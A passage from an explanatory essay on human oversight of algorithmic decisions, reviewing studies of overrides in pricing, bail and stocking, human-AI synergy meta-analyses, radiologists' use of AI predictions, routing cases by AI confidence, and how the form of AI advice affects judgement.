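At Zalando, a large European online fashion retailer, an algorithm sets a discount for each product in each country. Category managers, who specialise in a type of clothing, can override it. Their overrides can only lower a price, and they apply the same discount in every country. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*, ran two experiments that blocked overrides for some products without telling the category managers. (Three of the four researchers worked for Zalando.)

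The first experiment covered about 32,000 products in 12 countries and lasted 15 days. To limit the risk to the business, it included only the half of overrides that looked worst in advance. The company already had a way to estimate this, by predicting the profit margin at the human price and at the algorithm's price and comparing the two. The second experiment covered about 650,000 products in eight countries for 13 days and blocked overrides whatever their predicted quality. The table gives the effects of blocking on products that would otherwise have had an override:

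| Overrides blocked | Price | Revenue | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those predicted to be worst | +30% | −60% | +237% |
| All | +14% | −38% | No significant change |

The 237% looks dramatic because these products were making so little profit to begin with, and some groups of them were losing money. Still, the first experiment is good evidence that Zalando's worst overrides were expensive. The uniform discount is probably part of the reason, since a price cut that makes sense in one country may needlessly reduce profit in another.

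In the second experiment, blocking the better half of the overrides reduced profit, so those overrides had been worth making. Blocking the worse half seemed to increase profit, but the effect was not statistically significant. Huelden and colleagues conclude that the company should block overrides it forecasts to be poor and allow the rest. This seems sensible, though both experiments lasted only about two weeks, which is probably too short to capture the cost of clothes left unsold at the end of a season.

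### Bail judges

Angelova and colleagues studied 37,855 pretrial release decisions made by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city between October 2016 and March 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing a court date or being arrested again, and recommended release or detention. The judges overrode 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain, or 18% overall.

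A judge who jails nearly everyone will see little misconduct among the few defendants they release, without being any good at judging risk. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate:

ΔM = M(judge) − M(algorithm)

M is the share of released defendants who miss court or are arrested again. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants and 14 of the 80 do so, which makes M 17.5%. If the judge had instead released the 80 defendants the algorithm rated safest, 12 would have done so, and M would have been 15%. The difference, ΔM, is 2.5 percentage points, so the judge's discretion made the decisions less accurate.

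Nobody can observe what detained defendants would have done if released. But the court assigned cases to judges almost at random, so different judges saw similar defendants. The researchers used the results of judges who released nearly everyone at a given level of risk to estimate how defendants whom other judges detained would have behaved.

The judges' overrides raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, while the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of all the judges would have done better by choosing whom to override at random.

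The more accurate and less accurate judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, and for defendants who looked similar on the information it used. They differed in how they used private information. In a survey, the less accurate judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race, while the more accurate ones gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money. The less accurate judges also reacted to irrelevant events. After hearing a case in which someone had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, they detained more low-risk defendants in other cases.

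Restricting overrides to the best judges would be difficult because the estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to identify them reliably. Years of experience wouldn't identify them either, since the two groups had similar amounts. The most accurate judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement, but a judge's work history would be a crude way to decide who gets discretion.

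Angelova and colleagues could measure what these overrides were worth because the law gives bail judges one measurable aim, to release most defendants while keeping misconduct low. The method works less well where people can properly consider several aims, as in criminal sentencing or university admissions, because an override that looks like a mistake by one measure may be right by another. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a field experiment in college admissions, varies which of two equally defensible scores a reviewer sees and measures how much the choice of score affects their decision. This design avoids having to decide who is right.

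### When discretion pays

In the car-parts and bail studies, people did better than the algorithm when they knew something relevant that was missing from its data. This is most likely with a new product, which has little sales history, or when conditions are changing faster than the data can show. Zalando's category managers, for example, follow fashion trends that are hard to turn into data. Similarly, the phone company's model has no record of Ms Hale's mast, which hasn't started working yet.

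Another study of a car-parts retailer found that managers made better stocking decisions by overriding recommendations when a product was new or its demand was volatile. Managers overrode slightly more often in these cases, as Choi, Forker and colleagues explain in FM Magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance*, but they mostly didn't concentrate their overrides on new parts, despite having good reason to. The odds of an override were only 10% higher for a brand-new part than for a five-year-old one. If managers overrode 48% of recommendations for five-year-old parts, they would override about 50% for new ones.

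Whether a manager raises or lowers a forecast can also indicate how much the override is worth. Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, combined data from six studies on about 147,000 forecasts that people could adjust. The adjustments typically improved accuracy for only just over half the products. Raising a forecast was more likely to make it worse, while lowering it usually helped, especially when the reduction was large. Optimism is a plausible explanation, so a manager should perhaps need a better reason to raise a forecast than to lower it.

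Whether a manager's information is private depends on what the system can read. The Swiss tool, from 2005, and Zara's, from 2008, could not read a customer's letter of complaint, but a language model can. If the phone company connected one to its complaint notes and the network department's schedule, the manager would no longer have private information about the mast. The manager might still learn things in conversation that nobody writes down, but overrides that were worth making with an older system may not be worth making with a newer one.

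There is a case for keeping the power to override even if the average override loses money. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca mention pricing software that listed a textbook at $23 million, and a fault that priced thousands of products at £0.01 and cost some small sellers up to £100,000. An experiment on ordinary days may not include such a failure, so it could undervalue a person who would stop one. This supports letting people stop the system in an emergency, but it doesn't justify thousands of routine overrides that make decisions worse.

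Overrides can also help developers improve a system. In several studies that Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca cite, an algorithm left out costs or incentives that mattered to its users, and developers improved it once they understood why people overrode its advice.

### Too much trust and too little in the same organisation

An organisation can have over-reliance and under-reliance at the same time, even among the same people. In the parts-stocking study, managers overrode 48% of the recommendations. Judged by what would probably have sold, Choi and colleagues estimate that:

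- 53% of all decisions were right, whether the manager followed the recommendation or changed it in the right direction.
- 38% were overrides that the managers probably shouldn't have made, which is under-reliance.
- 10% were recommendations that the managers accepted but could possibly have improved, which is over-reliance.

(The percentages add up to 101 because of rounding.) About four in five overrides were therefore probably mistakes, yet the managers also let through errors that they might have caught. Telling them to trust the algorithm more would probably lead to fewer bad overrides but more missed errors, and telling them to be more sceptical would probably do the reverse. They need to get better at telling when the algorithm is right and when it is wrong.

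Pressure from other people can make this harder. The same retailer supplied both its own stores and independent ones. According to the managers, the independent owners seemed more careful with cash and saw the algorithm as a sales ploy. Managers overrode the algorithm equally often for both, but 37% of their overrides for independent stores reduced the stock, compared with 7% for the company's own stores. These reductions were often worse decisions because the part would probably have sold. The managers appear to have been accommodating the owners, so training managers to forecast better might not help much.

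Incentives can also change how often a person follows a system's advice. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before they faced re-election. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct rates barely changed. The judges seem to have been responding to public scrutiny rather than to new information about the defendants.

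The wording of the output matters too, because a recommendation can influence people separately from the prediction behind it. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2024) used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in only some cases. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 40% in marginal cases. One possible reason is that a judge who releases someone on a system's advice can more easily defend the decision if it goes wrong. A manager at the phone company might accept a doubtful discount for the same reason, but override a good recommendation because it conflicts with how the team has always worked.

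## Whether people and AI decide better together

The phone company has a manager review the AI's offers because it expects the two to decide better together than either would alone. The usual argument for this has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The person has information that the AI lacks.
2. The person can tell when that information matters.
3. The person weighs it correctly against the AI's output.
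4. So the person and the AI together do better than either alone.

All three premises hold in Ms Hale's case. The manager knows about the new mast, sees that it matters because Ms Hale complained about her signal, and lets it outweigh the AI's recommendation to offer a discount. The argument needs all three premises. A manager who knows about the mast but doesn't connect it with Ms Hale will do no better than the AI, and a manager who cancels an offer whenever a customer sounds cheerful on the phone will probably do worse.

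### Comparing people, AI and the two combined

The most direct way to test whether people and AI decide better together is to give the same task to people, to an AI and to the two together. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 such experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It distinguishes *augmentation*, where the combination does better than the person alone, from *synergy*, where it does better than either alone. People who argue for combining the two usually expect synergy.

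The experiments scored performance in different ways, so the researchers converted each result to a common scale called Hedges' g:

g = (average score of the combination − average score of the baseline) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely scores vary. A g of −0.5 therefore means that the combination scored half a standard deviation below the baseline. (The full formula also includes a small correction for small samples.) Many experiments tested several conditions, which gave 370 results in all:

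| Comparison | g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Combination against the person alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Combination against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, in decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, in creation tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The same, where the person was better than the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI was better than the person | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

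People did better with AI than without it, but on average the combination did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The losses were in decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options. In creation tasks, such as writing or making images, the combination seemed to do better than either alone, but there were only 34 results and the gain could be due to chance.

Two tasks from one of the studies show why it matters whether people or the AI are better on their own. The AI was 73% accurate both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at classifying pictures of birds. On the hotel reviews, people were 55% accurate alone and 69% accurate with the AI, so they would have done better to follow it every time. On the birds, people were 81% accurate alone and 90% accurate with the AI, which was better than either alone. In MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*,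 Malone suggests that people who are better than the AI at a task are probably also better at knowing when to trust it. This is plausible, but the meta-analysis did not test it.

The results apply mainly to systems in which the AI gives its output and a person then makes the final decision, as was the case in more than 95% of those studied. Many laboratory tasks also give people no information that the AI lacks. Someone judging a hotel review sees the same text as the AI, for example, whereas the phone company's manager may have spoken to the customer. The average could therefore underestimate what people contribute at work.

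### What newer AI changes

The experiments in the meta-analysis mostly used older kinds of AI, but the average result has not improved with generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis on 420 papers about generative AI, almost none of which were in the first analysis. People again did better with AI than without it (g = 0.53), but the combination again did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.35, 95% confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18). The second figure comes from only 54 experiments, because most researchers had not tested the AI by itself. It shrinks to −0.20 without eight outlying experiments, but remains statistically significant.

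AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers for this update. A different AI model rechecked the figures from 30 papers and found no errors, though the human checks were small.

As AI improves, it also becomes less common for the person to be the better decision-maker, which is the case where the first meta-analysis found gains. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a randomised trial published in 2024 in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases. The median score was 76% for those with access to a language model and 74% for those without, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who worked without it.

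On some tasks, working with people may improve little on the AI alone, even if the team always knows whose judgement to trust. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports that people were right and the AI was wrong on only 8.9% of items, so always choosing the right judgement could raise accuracy by at most 8.9 percentage points over the AI alone. Simply combining the two sets of judgements raised it by 0.4 points.

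For a related paper, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people. With the kinds of AI assistance they tested, people corrected the AI's errors less often, even when their overall accuracy rose.

Conversation with an AI may work better than receiving a recommendation. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) analysed 667 people's answers to multiple-choice questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning. People answered 55.5% of the questions correctly alone. They then worked with one of two language models, which added an estimated 24 percentage points with GPT-4o, which was 71% accurate by itself, and 16 points with a small Llama model that was only 39% accurate by itself. People also improved on questions that the AI could not answer alone, so they were not just copying its answers.

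When Riedl and Weidmann applied the same method to an experiment in which the AI gave fixed advice and people could not reply, the advice helped only on questions the AI got right. On every question it got wrong, people with the advice did worse than people without it. A manager reading a list of recommended offers is in a similar position. The result from the conversational experiment is encouraging, but both models date from 2024, and a model that was 39% accurate left people much more room to contribute than current models would.

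### Whether people could learn to do better

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) argue in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* that the first meta-analysis is too pessimistic because the experiments gave people little chance to learn. In a typical experiment, people did about 30 tasks in one session, without practice or feedback on which answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions with this feedback. The December 2025 version of the paper had a bolder title, *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*.

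When Berger and colleagues reanalysed the data, synergy tended to be slightly positive with feedback (g = 0.12) and slightly negative without it (g = −0.17), but neither figure was clearly different from zero. The difference was larger when the AI also explained its output (g = 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without it). One interpretation is that people can use an explanation to judge an AI's reliability only if they later find out whether the AI was right.

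The evidence for this is thin. Only 24 of the 370 results involved both explanations and feedback, and their 95% interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48. No experiment randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not, so the experiments with feedback may have differed from the rest in other ways. Berger and colleagues call for experiments that would settle the question.

Feedback also has to contain the right information. The doctors in the invented-disease experiments saw every outcome and still overrated a useless drug, and the phone company's manager could misjudge the offers in the same way. Even good feedback may only teach people to follow an AI that performs better than they do. To beat it, they need to have information it lacks and combine that information correctly with its advice.

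### What radiologists knew and how they used it

The radiology experiment by Agarwal and colleagues tested these steps separately. Its 227 professional radiologists estimated the probability of disease under four conditions: with a chest X-ray alone, or with the X-ray plus an AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, or both. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results, while the AI used only the X-ray. The researchers scored the answers against the pooled opinion of five experienced chest specialists, because most of these diseases have no definitive test.

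The clinical history brought the radiologists' assessments 4% closer to the specialists' opinion. This supports the premise that people have useful information the AI lacks. For example, a cloudy area on an X-ray could be pus or blood. Pneumonia is likely if the patient has a persistent cough, but cancer becomes more likely without one.

The AI's predictions did not help the radiologists on average, although the AI was more accurate than 78% of them. Seeing the predictions did influence the radiologists, reducing the gap between their assessments and the AI's by 18%. The predictions helped when the AI was confident that a disease was absent and hurt when it was uncertain, and these effects cancelled out. A statistical formula that combined the AI's predictions with the radiologists' own assessments would have been more accurate than 86% of the radiologists. The information needed for synergy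 was therefore available, but the radiologists lost the benefit when they combined it themselves.

Agarwal and colleagues estimate that the radiologists gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of its proper weight (0.26, where 1 is correct) and their own assessment nearly full weight (0.88). Underweighting good advice loses some of its benefit, but it can't explain why the advice made some assessments worse. The researchers attribute that to double counting.

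### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose half of all patients have a disease, and a shadow on the X-ray raises the probability to 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. A radiologist and an AI both detect the shadow, and each gives a probability of 80%. The AI's output adds no new information, so the right answer is still 80%. But a radiologist who treats it as the result of a separate test will multiply the odds, get 4 × 4 = 16 to 1, and conclude that the probability is 94%.

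Double counting can also push an assessment in the wrong direction. Suppose that only 10% of patients have the disease. The radiologist looks at an X-ray and estimates 50%. The AI's prediction, which reflects everything the radiologist saw in the image and some details the radiologist missed, is 30%. The radiologist should come down to 30%. But 30% is well above the usual 10%, so someone who treats the prediction as separate evidence will take it as a further sign of disease and go up:

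| How the radiologist treats the AI's 30% | Calculation | Final estimate |
|---|---|---|
| As a better reading of the same X-ray | Adopt the AI's figure | 30% |
| As separate evidence, with full weight | Odds of 1 × 3.86 | 79% |
| As separate evidence, with a weight of 0.26 | Odds of 1 × 3.86^0.26 = 1.42 | 59% |

The 1 is the radiologist's own odds (50% is 1 to 1). The 3.86 is the AI's odds divided by the usual odds, or (3/7) ÷ (1/9). Underweighting the AI reduces the error here, but the radiologist's estimate still rises from 50% instead of falling.

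Agarwal and colleagues estimate that in 22.5% of the radiologists' assessments, counting the same evidence twice would have moved the answer in the opposite direction from a correct calculation. In those cases, seeing the AI's prediction moved radiologists 4.2 percentage points further from the specialists' opinion. In another 25.1%, where double counting should do no harm, seeing the prediction moved them 9.5 points closer.

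The experiment used an AI published in 2019, and the radiologists had seen only 50 examples of its output beforehand, so more practice or training might reduce these errors. The phone company should still expect its manager to make them. If the model's score already reflects Ms Hale's falling usage, a manager who becomes more certain she will leave after seeing the drop in her file is counting it twice.

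### Dividing cases between people and AI

If people are bad at combining their own judgement with an AI's, an organisation can assign each case to one or the other. Agarwal and colleagues calculated the best way to divide cases for one of the lung conditions in the radiology experiment. Even if missing the condition were so serious that the price of a radiologist's time hardly mattered, only 51% of cases would go to a radiologist. In most of those cases, the radiologist would do better without seeing the AI's prediction.

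*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) tested such a division in a fact-checking experiment. Participants judged whether statements from Wikipedia were true, and could look things up. The AI, GPT-4o without internet access, gave a probability x that each statement was true. The researchers had adjusted these probabilities to be *calibrated*, meaning that about 80% of the statements given an x of 0.8 were true.

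If the AI decides alone, it calls a statement true when x is above 0.5 and false when x is below it, so its accuracy is whichever is larger, x or 1 − x. Let V(x) be the share of such statements that people judge correctly when they can see x. The best rule is then to give a statement to a person if

V(x) > max(x, 1 − x)

and otherwise to let the AI decide. The researchers estimated V from 1,501 people who judged 30 statements each. When the AI was completely undecided (x = 0.5), people were right 62% of the time and the AI would have been right half the time. When x was 0.81, people were right about 79% of the time, slightly less often than if they had simply followed the AI. People did better than the AI when x was between 0.33 and 0.69, so the rule gave them those statements and left the rest to the AI.

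The researchers then tried out several arrangements on about 2,000 other people:

| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People, without the AI's probability | 68.9% |
| People, with the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| The AI | 73.3% |
| The AI when confident, otherwise people without its probability | 74.7% |
| The AI when confident, otherwise people with its probability | 74.9% |

Dividing the statements between people and the AI worked better than giving them all to one or the other. The average human time per statement also fell, from about 45 seconds to 20 under the last arrangement. Showing people the AI's probability for the statements they judged added only 0.2 points, which could be chance, so nearly all the benefit came from giving each statement to the right decision-maker.

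The participants were poor at judging when they could rely on their own information. Of the statements they rated as definitely false, 29% were true, and of those they rated as definitely true, 16% were false. The researchers estimate that correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting the weight people gave the AI would have added only 0.1. The radiologists, by contrast, judged their own evidence fairly accurately but gave too little weight to the AI's. The researchers suggest that professionals may understand their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs are more open to advice but overrate themselves. An organisation would need to find out which problem its staff have before training them.

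People can add less when the AI is more accurate. The researchers recalculated how to divide the statements between people and AI for GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, with web search. Sol alone was 86.4% accurate. The share of statements worth giving to people fell from 45.5% with GPT-4o to 13.9%, and the gain over leaving everything to the AI fell from 2.3 percentage points to 0.4. If people made every decision with Sol's help, accuracy would drop to 83.0%. The results involving people are predictions, which assume that people would respond to Sol's probabilities as they did to GPT-4o's. Sol's true accuracy is probably higher, because 12 of the 20 apparent errors the researchers checked were on statements whose official answer was wrong or ambiguous.

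Fact-checking is also a task in which people have little private information. The manager who knows about the mast has more to contribute, as the car-parts buyers did with new products. But a rule based only on the AI's confidence won't send Ms Hale's case to the manager if that confidence is high. The company would need a second rule, such as sending the manager the case of every customer who has recently complained.

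Dividing cases by confidence also means nobody reviews the AI's confident mistakes. Mr Pryce, who has written twice to say he is leaving, has a low score and would never reach the manager. It therefore matters much more that the scores are well calibrated than it does when a person looks at every case. If customers start behaving differently and the scores become unreliable, the rule will keep sending the wrong cases to the AI until someone updates it.

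### Reasons for human decisions that do not depend on accuracy

An organisation may want a person to decide even if the AI is more accurate. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that legal, ethical or safety reasons can rule out full automation. In that case, the organisation only needs to know whether the AI improves the person's decisions, and on average it does.

One such reason is legitimacy, the right to make a decision. A judge who sends someone to jail acts under a public law, holds office through a public process and has to hear the defendant first. A vendor's risk model has no such standing, and a defendant cannot argue with its score. One objection is that legitimacy comes from the procedure, not the person who applies it. Most people accept a fine from a speed camera because a legislature set the limit and they can appeal. A legislature could adopt a tested model in the same way, and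 the model's decisions might then be more legitimate than the hunches of an official who never has to explain them. This objection is convincing for rules that the public can inspect and change. It doesn't apply to a model that a company keeps secret, and even a public model needs people to hear appeals.

A separate concern is answerability. Someone refused a loan or a benefit should be able to demand an explanation from a person who will face consequences if the decision was wrong, and software can't face consequences. But a manager who approves a thousand recommendations a month can't explain them either. Blaming that manager for errors there was no time to find may even protect the people who chose the system and set its targets. Car makers answer for faulty brakes without having an employee approve each use of them. Leaving aside legal responsibility, answerability is a good reason to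 put a named person in charge of the system, with the power to change it, but a weaker reason to have someone approve every case.

People may also disagree about what a good decision is. A statement on Wikipedia is true or false, but the Swiss caseworkers disagreed about whether their main job was to get people back to work quickly or to improve their lives. No measure of accuracy can settle that. A caseworker can balance the two aims for each client, but a jobseeker's treatment then depends on which caseworker they get. If the employment service had to write its aims into a system, it would have to choose them openly and apply them to everyone.

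That is a strong argument for setting goals centrally when cases are numerous and similar. But some conflicts between goals only become apparent in a particular case. Suppose the phone company's model recommends a discount to keep a customer on an expensive contract, and the manager learns from a call that the customer can't afford even the discounted price. The company has set the model to reduce departures, so the model will keep recommending the offer unless someone has the authority to decide that keeping this customer is the wrong goal.

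## How the form of AI advice affects human judgement

The way a system presents its advice can influence even a manager who is free to reject it. At Zara, for example, franchise managers followed more of the pricing advice after the company added one comparison figure to the screen. The phone company could present its analysis of Ms Hale in at least five forms:

| Form | What the manager sees | What the manager still has to do |
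|---|---|---|
| Alert | "This customer needs a careful decision." | Find the problem, think of responses and choose one |
| Score | "71% chance of leaving." | Find the cause, think of responses and choose one |
| Set of options | "Call about the new mast, £50 discount, or no contact." | Choose one |
| Single recommendation | "Offer the £50 discount." | Accept or reject it |
| Recommendation with an argument | "Offer the £50 discount, because her usage has halved and customers like her respond to price." | Judge the argument, then accept or reject the discount |

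An alert is an *attention signal*, which marks a decision as important without suggesting what to do. A recommendation is an *action signal*, which names a specific action.

### Chess players with alerts and recommended moves

*Action vs. Attention Signals for Human-AI Collaboration* (Poulidis, Ge and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of signal in an experiment with about 300 chess players from 55 countries. The players ranged from amateurs to elite professionals, and 36 held official master titles. Because chess programs are so strong, the advice was extremely accurate and the researchers could easily measure the quality of each decision.

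Participants played full games. In some games, the AI picked out critical moments and showed the player the best move. In others, it marked such moments as important but showed no move, and in the rest it gave no help. The researchers looked at the move the player made after receiving the signal, the moves that followed and the result of the game.

Recommended moves improved the immediate decision most, but players made more mistakes and took longer to decide on the moves that followed, when they were on their own again. Alerts improved the immediate decision less but led to stronger play afterwards. Both kinds of signal were better than no help.

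Alerts worked much better for experts than for novices. INSEAD Knowledge's *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?* reports that alerts gave expert players over 70% of the benefit of recommended moves. This suggests that experts could often find a good move themselves once they knew that the moment called for extra thought. Less experienced players often needed to see the move.

Poulidis and colleagues call the decline after a recommended move the "uncharted waters" effect. They think the advice interrupted players' thinking and reduced their effort, leaving them less prepared for what came next. One participant said, "I got lazy and just trusted the (action) signals without calculating." A player who hasn't worked out why a move is good may not know how to follow it up.

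### When the best move is too hard to follow up

The move itself may also be part of the problem. A chess program chooses its move on the assumption that the player will continue perfectly, which people don't. Suppose a player has two possible moves (the figures are invented):

| Move | Chance of winning with perfect play afterwards | Chance of winning with this player's own play afterwards |
|---|---|---|
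| Sharp attack | 90% | 45% |
| Quiet defence | 70% | 60% |

The program would recommend the attack, although this player would do better with the defence. Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, propose recommending the move with the highest value for the person who has to continue:

Q_H(s, a) = E[R(s, a) + V_H(s′)]

Here s is the current position, a is the move and s′ is the position it leads to. R is any immediate reward, and V_H is the average result when players of this standard continue from a given position. The gain from giving advice is Q_H(s, a) − V_H(s), the expected result after the recommended move minus the expected result if the player is left alone. A system that can interrupt only a few times should do so where this gain is largest.

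To estimate V_H, Narayanan and colleagues trained a model of human play on 256 million positions from online games. They then recruited 20 club players for 600 games, each starting just after a move that had been chosen for the player. Players rated below 2000 won significantly more often after moves chosen to suit them than after the program's best moves, which left them in positions they couldn't handle. The strongest players did equally well after either. Nobody received any advice during these games, so the weaker players' results can't be due to trusting advice and ceasing to think.

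The researchers had picked positions where they expected a gain of at least 20 percentage points, so the experiment doesn't show how common the problem is. In simulations from random positions, moves suited to the player did only about 2% better than the program's own moves for weak players and 0.3% better for strong ones.

The right recommendation also depends on how much help will follow. In simulated full games with weak players, moves suited to those players worked better than the program's best moves, even when the AI made up to half of the moves. With strong players, the program's best moves worked better once the AI made more than about 5% of the moves. An organisation that advises its staff at every step can therefore recommend more ambitious actions than one that advises them only once. If the phone company recommends a complicated change of contract to a new employee, it should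 be ready to help with the customer's questions.

### How far management resembles chess

Some management decisions resemble moves in a chess game because each one affects the next. A caseworker who enrols a jobseeker on a course has to decide what to do if the jobseeker drops out, which is harder without knowing why the system suggested the course. But when the retention manager works through a list of customers, accepting a discount for one doesn't make the next case harder to decide.

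The manager could still lose the habit of thinking about customers. Poulidis and colleagues give the example of a loan officer who gets used to following recommendations and then struggles when the system gives none for an application. This is plausible, but the experiment measured later moves in a chess game, so it can't show what happens to someone's judgement over months or years.

Other differences make alerts look better at work than in chess. The chess AI's moves were almost always right, while the phone company's offers often won't be. The chess player and the AI also have the same information about the board, whereas the manager knows about the new mast near Ms Hale's home, which isn't in the company's system. An alert leaves the manager free to use that knowledge, but a recommendation to offer her a discount may discourage the manager from using it.

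Critical moments are much easier to identify in chess, where a program can calculate how much worse the second-best move is than the best one. For the phone company, the equivalent is a customer for whom the choice of offer makes a big difference, and a risk score can't identify these customers. Good alerts therefore require estimates of treatment effects, as good recommendations do.

Responding to an alert also takes time and effort. Poulidis and colleagues accept that a reliable recommendation may be better for someone who is tired or in a hurry. Their example is a pilot who is about to hit another aircraft and needs an instruction to change course.

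### Choosing from a short list

A system can also narrow the options and leave the final choice to the person. Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, tested this with 1,600 people playing a wildfire-fighting game. At each turn, the player chose a burning tile on a map. The AI rated the burning tiles, and the screen faded out those the player was not allowed to pick.

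The system scales the AI's ratings so that the best action scores 1 and the worst scores 0. It then allows every action whose rating q(a) is close enough to the best:

C = {a : q(a) ≥ 1 − ε}

(The real system also gives the lower-rated actions a small random boost, which helps the designers find the best ε.) Suppose the phone company's model rates the discount for Ms Hale at 1, a call about the mast at 0.85, a handset at 0.3 and no contact at 0. If ε is 0.1, the manager can offer only the discount. If ε is 0.2, the manager can choose between the discount and the call, and if it is 1, any of the four.

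Players who chose from a narrowed set of actions scored about 30% higher than people playing alone and over 2% higher than the AI playing alone. Most combinations of people and AI don't achieve this synergy. One reason may be that players didn't have to judge when to trust the AI, because the system had already ruled out the actions it rated as poor.

The gain over the AI was small, however, and players could not choose anything outside the set. In the wildfire game, the AI could rate every tile, but the phone company's model may not include calling about the mast among its options. A strict short list would then prevent the manager's best override. The company could add an "other" button, but managers might use it for bad overrides too, so the result of the experiment might no longer hold.

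### Explanations and sources

In a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues, explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's advice, whether the advice was right or wrong. Designers often add explanations hoping that people will notice bad reasoning, but people may take an explanation as a sign of competence instead of checking what it contains.

Language models can write much more fluent explanations than the systems of 2021 could, and the problem has persisted. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), 308 people answered factual questions with the help of a chatbot called Theta, whose answers the researchers had prepared using language models. One question was whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Some answers were right and some were wrong, and they came with an explanation, three links to sources, both or neither. The first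 two columns of figures below are the study's results. The last two use them to work out how often people would be right overall, assuming that they would react in the same way to a more or less reliable AI:

| What came with the answer | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when the AI was wrong | People's accuracy if the AI is right 50% of the time | People's accuracy if the AI is right 90% of the time |
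|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers, while sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones. Agreement with wrong answers was high partly because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong on their own.

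The last column shows why an organisation might miss the harm that explanations do. If the AI is usually right, explanations improve overall accuracy by making people follow it more, even though they also make people worse at catching its mistakes. This could be a good trade for £5 phone calls, where a mistake costs little, but would be a bad one if the company kept the manager specifically to catch mistakes.

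An explanation can also expose an error. One wrong explanation stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which would make the share about half. People were more accurate when a wrong explanation contradicted itself like this. But only three of the 12 wrong explanations did, so an organisation can't rely on such contradictions to reveal an AI's errors.

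When people had sources but no explanation, they opened a source in only about 28% of cases. The links led to other websites, and checking them took effort. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of fact-checking, put the documents next to the claim, the AI's prediction and the explanation. About two-thirds of participants opened every document available, and nearly all opened at least one for each claim. With the evidence beside the claim, people could judge the AI's output successfully whatever kind of explanation they received, and explanations did not necessarily lead to over-reliance.

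*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which appears to report the same experiment, also reports that when people used the evidence, they relied less on the AI and were more confident in their decisions. People chose when to open the documents, and may have done so mainly when they already had doubts. Still, the contrast with the 28% suggests that the phone company should show Ms Hale's complaints on the same screen as the recommendation, rather than in a system the manager has to log in to separately.

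### Deciding before seeing the advice

The company could hide the AI's recommendation until the manager has recorded a decision. The manager then has to look at the file, and any disagreement with the AI becomes obvious. This is a *cognitive forcing function*, a feature that makes people stop and think before they continue. The idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, where checklists serve the same purpose.

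*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) recounts a 2021 study in which Buçinca and colleagues tested forcing functions, including having people decide before seeing the AI's advice. These reduced over-reliance compared with ordinary explanations, but people disliked the designs that worked best. Deciding first also takes time, which is a problem for the manager with a thousand names to review.

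Answering before seeing the AI's advice doesn't prevent people from deferring to it afterwards. In the aircraft experiment by Kahn and colleagues, everyone answered first, and some still switched to the AI's wrong answer.

Deciding first is also harder to apply to a language model's work, because few people would write a report themselves before asking an AI to write it. Ghosh and colleagues therefore tested prompts that make people examine the AI's plan. They had 214 people review plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. One group had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, another had to consider what would happen if a key step changed, a third did both, and a fourth did neither.

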